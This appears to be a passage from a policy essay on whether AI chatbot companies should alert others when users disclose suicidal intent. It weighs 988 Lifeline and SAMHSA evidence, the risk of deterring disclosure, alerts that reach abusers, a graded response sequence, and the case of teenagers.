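The argument for overriding a user's refusal of help is that people who want to die usually also want to live. Vibrant Emotional Health's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention that may involve police?* (2022) cites research finding that this ambivalence is typical. If so, a refusal at the worst moment is a poor guide to what the person would want a week later. Someone who is already injured may also be unable to consent.

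This argument is stronger for sending a paramedic to an attempt in progress than for sending the police to someone who has described a plan. The 988 Lifeline (2024) acknowledges the "questionable efficacy" of a law enforcement response to suicide risk. The dispatch figures show how often help was sent, but not whether the person was better off.

### Fear of being reported

In an April 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, cited by Drapeau, 41% were concerned that calling 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital and 23% that they might end up in jail. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* reports that around one in five people worried about police or hospital. That figure apparently comes from the same poll, so it may count only the stronger answers. By either figure, the fear is far more common than the outcomes themselves. But it isn't irrational for someone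 with an immediate plan, since they belong to the group in which a quarter of calls lead to help being sent without the caller's agreement.

Polls like this don't show how many people stayed silent as a result. Some people clearly do stay silent, such as the woman in Tang and colleagues' interviews who avoided the crisis line. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) draws mainly on accounts from people who have sought help, and calls for an end to interventions without consent. People who had bad experiences were probably more willing to contribute to it, so the report is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

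SAMHSA's *2025 National Guidelines for a Behavioral Health Coordinated System of Crisis Care* (2025) warn that people who have been restrained or secluded, or have seen it happen to others, may resist seeking help in a later crisis. This is plausible and fits what survivors have told researchers about coercive wards, but the guidelines cite no study for it. Measuring the effect would require a comparison group of people in equal danger who received no involuntary intervention, and such people are very hard to find.

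The evidence on injuries is no better. The Bazelon Center's *A New Day or More of the Same* (2022), by disability-rights lawyers, warned that the new 988 number could lead to more police responses and "needless deaths", especially among Black and Brown people, but this was a prediction rather than a count. According to CBS News, the 988 data don't show how many involuntary rescues involved police rather than paramedics.

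How much deterrence matters depends on what the conversation achieves without an alert. Suppose that confiding in a chatbot that never alerts anyone lowers a suicidal user's risk of death by an amount *b*, and that confiding in one that can send alerts lowers it by a larger amount *a*. Suppose also that a share *d* of these users stop confiding once they know about the alerts, and get no help elsewhere. Alerts then save lives overall only if

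(1 − d) × a > b, or equivalently d < 1 − b/a.

If a chatbot with alerts protects the people who confide in it twice as well as one without, alerts do more harm than good once over half of those people stop confiding. If the conversation alone doesn't protect people, alerts are worth having even if most people stop confiding. So a company risks little by adding alerts to a chatbot that only offers sympathy, but a lot if its chatbot persuades people to call a friend.

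I don't think anyone could put reliable numbers into this formula yet. It also leaves out injuries, false alarms and people who would tell a friend instead of a chatbot. *d* probably varies a great deal, and people who have previously been forced into hospital are probably among the first to go quiet.

### Alerts that reach an abuser

An alert can be dangerous if it goes to the wrong person. The 988 Lifeline plans for a similar risk when someone calls about another person who may be suicidal. It advises counsellors to keep the caller anonymous if revealing the caller's identity might put either person in more danger, and gives the example of a victim of interpersonal violence.

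A company that messages a user's partner or parent needs the same caution, but usually knows less about the user's situation. A counsellor can ask whether it is safe to talk and who else is in the house, while an automated system may have only a name on a family subscription. Even if the company discloses only that self-harm came up, a controlling man learns that his partner has been confiding in a chatbot, and he may demand to read the conversation.

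Letting users choose the contact in advance, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact does, removes much of this risk, but a controlling partner can insist on being chosen. Users should therefore be able to change the contact without the old one receiving a notice, which a tester can easily check. A company should also never pick a recipient from billing or household data alone. Relying on a chosen contact still misses people like Rottenberg, who wanted nobody to know and might never have named anyone.

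### What trauma-informed crisis guidance allows

SAMHSA applies its six principles directly to crisis services, but the guidelines still allow intervention without consent. Under the guidelines, services should have a "no force first" culture, in which staff try everything else before coercion. They should also be open about when they would intervene without consent, have a way to handle complaints, and count involuntary interventions so they can reduce them.

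Calling a chatbot trauma-informed doesn't settle whether it may ever trigger an alert, because people who use the term disagree about involuntary intervention. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists trauma-informed training among the things a crisis response needs, but it also rules out all involuntary services and would remove the police as default responders. Under SAMHSA's version, which this standard would be built on, a chatbot may trigger an alert, but only after gentler steps have failed or when there is no time for them.

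### A graded sequence for a chatbot

The helpline rules can be turned into five steps, each taking more control away from the user and requiring more information than the one before.

| Step | What the chatbot needs to know | What it often can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Whether the user means themselves, and means now | Whether the answer is honest |
| Offer options | Country, language, what the user has already tried | Whether someone could overhear a call |
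| Plan together | What helps the user, and whom they trust | Whether those people are safe, and who might read the plan |
| Offer a human | Which service is open and covers the user's area | Whether the user will stay until someone answers |
| Alert someone | Identity, exact location and a safe recipient | Often all three |

A general-purpose chatbot should wait for some sign of danger, then ask directly about suicide. It can use much the same questions as the 988 Lifeline, whose two standard questions are whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The answers help to distinguish an old memory or a general wish to be dead from a plan for tonight. The Lifeline's counsellors ask everyone, because everyone has contacted a suicide prevention service, and in text conversations they should ask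 within about five to seven messages.

A chatbot should offer options and explain what each could lead to, so that users can make an informed choice. If a user asks whether a helpline will send the police, the chatbot could explain that 988 centres have sent emergency services without the caller's agreement on around 1% of calls, but much more often when the counsellor believed the caller was about to attempt suicide. Quoting only the 1% figure would mislead someone with an immediate plan. Someone who isn't in immediate danger might prefer a warmline, a phone or text service run by people who have had mental health problems themselves.

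**Planning together.** A safety plan is a short list that a person writes with a helper to use in their next crisis. It covers their warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, people and professionals they can contact, and how to make their surroundings safer. SAMHSA cites studies in which safety planning combined with follow-up phone calls led to better engagement with treatment, less risk of hospitalisation and less suicidal behaviour. These studies tested the plan and the calls together, so they can't show how well a plan would work without the calls, or with software in place of the helper.

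Staff interviewed for *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* found safety planning easier with callers who were open and trusting, and thought callers' past experience with crisis services affected this. Planning may therefore be harder with someone whom an earlier service coerced. A chatbot could start with the parts of the plan the user is willing to fill in and leave the rest blank. It should also ask before saving the plan, since a plan that names a trusted friend could endanger both the user and the friend if an abuser found it.

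A chatbot should offer users contact with a human. In the scoping review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, all nine studies of telephone helplines reported less suicidal distress after calls, but getting callers to the next service is harder. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 654 callers in which only 41.9% followed through when a helpline referred them to health care. The rate was 76.7% among those already in treatment and 26.1% among those who were not.

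Many of the people who most need a helpline probably won't call a number given at the end of a reply. SAMHSA recommends "warm hand-offs" between helplines, in which staff on both lines share information. A chatbot could similarly open a chat with a counsellor and, if the user agrees, pass on a short summary so that the user doesn't have to start again. The operator has to build this into every version of the product. When Hepburn tested ChatGPT's voice mode, it offered no crisis resources even after explicit statements about suicide, although the text version did.

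Follow-up may matter as much as the first contact. SAMHSA reports that 79.6% of callers interviewed 6 to 12 weeks after a crisis call said follow-up calls had stopped them from attempting suicide. There was no comparison group, and people are not always right about what they would otherwise have done, but a chatbot could easily offer follow-up. It would need the user's permission first, because someone else could see a message on the user's locked phone asking how they are feeling.

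A company should alert someone without the user's consent only if the user is at imminent risk or already attempting suicide, and gentler steps have failed or would take too long. A trained person should make the decision. The 988 Lifeline requires that counsellors can reach a supervisor at all hours and that every dispatch of emergency services is reviewed, ideally within 72 hours. The reviewers ask whether something less invasive could have worked. A company could hold the same reviews and publish how many alerts it sent without consent, how many were mistaken and how many reached someone who was unsafe for the user.

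Even when a chatbot is right to send for help, help may not arrive. CBS News reports that 988 counsellors can't see a caller's exact location, though in rare cases they can ask an emergency dispatcher to try to find it. In Drapeau's figures, responders failed to find the person in about one in seven dispatches. A chatbot company may know only a user's email address and rough location. It could solve this by recording every user's name and exact location, but a person hiding from an abuser needs to avoid that kind of record.

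For most adults who haven't chosen a contact, the company lacks the information to send help safely. It is better to connect them to a trained counsellor, who can ask where they are and who is with them, and who follows rules about when to act without consent. If a suicide attempt is under way, the chatbot should skip the earlier steps, urge the user to call the emergency number or get someone nearby to call, and bring in a human at once.

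### Children and teenagers

The case for telling someone is stronger when the user is a child. Parents are responsible for their child's safety and can stay with the child through the night, which no helpline can do. Reiley opposes banning chatbots for under-18s as unrealistic, but thinks families should accept much less privacy on children's phones.

Official guidance also relies heavily on the family. The American Hospital Association (2022) summarises SAMHSA's earlier guidelines for young people, which recommend care in the least restrictive setting possible and, if safe, at home. The 2025 guidelines add that hospital is typically a last resort because removing a child from home is often traumatic. They also recommend that staff work with the family on a safety plan, and that services avoid involving child welfare agencies unnecessarily but train staff to know when the law requires them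 to report abuse.

All of this depends on the home being safe, which a chatbot can't check. But before an alert goes out, it could ask a teenager which adult they would want to know and whether they are afraid of anyone at home. An adult should still hear about the danger, but the teenager's answers should affect which one. If a girl writes that she wants to die because of what her father does to her, a message to her father could put her in more danger. A trained reviewer should handle that case and find another adult or contact child protection. Because a frightened teenager may not say so, families should also be able to name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, when they link accounts.

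A 17-year-old has a better claim to privacy than a 10-year-old, and may be more easily put off by automated alerts to parents. Both should know what triggers an alert, and what the adult will see, before they confide anything. No one yet knows whether these alerts prevent deaths, or how many teenagers stop writing when they find out about them.

A parent who receives an alert also needs to know what to do next. When relatives call about someone in danger, the 988 Lifeline suggests that counsellors set up a three-way conversation, ask the relative to stay close until the person can see a professional, or have the relative take the person to one. An alert could connect the parent directly to such a counsellor, who would also hear how the parent reacts and might notice if the child isn't safe with them.
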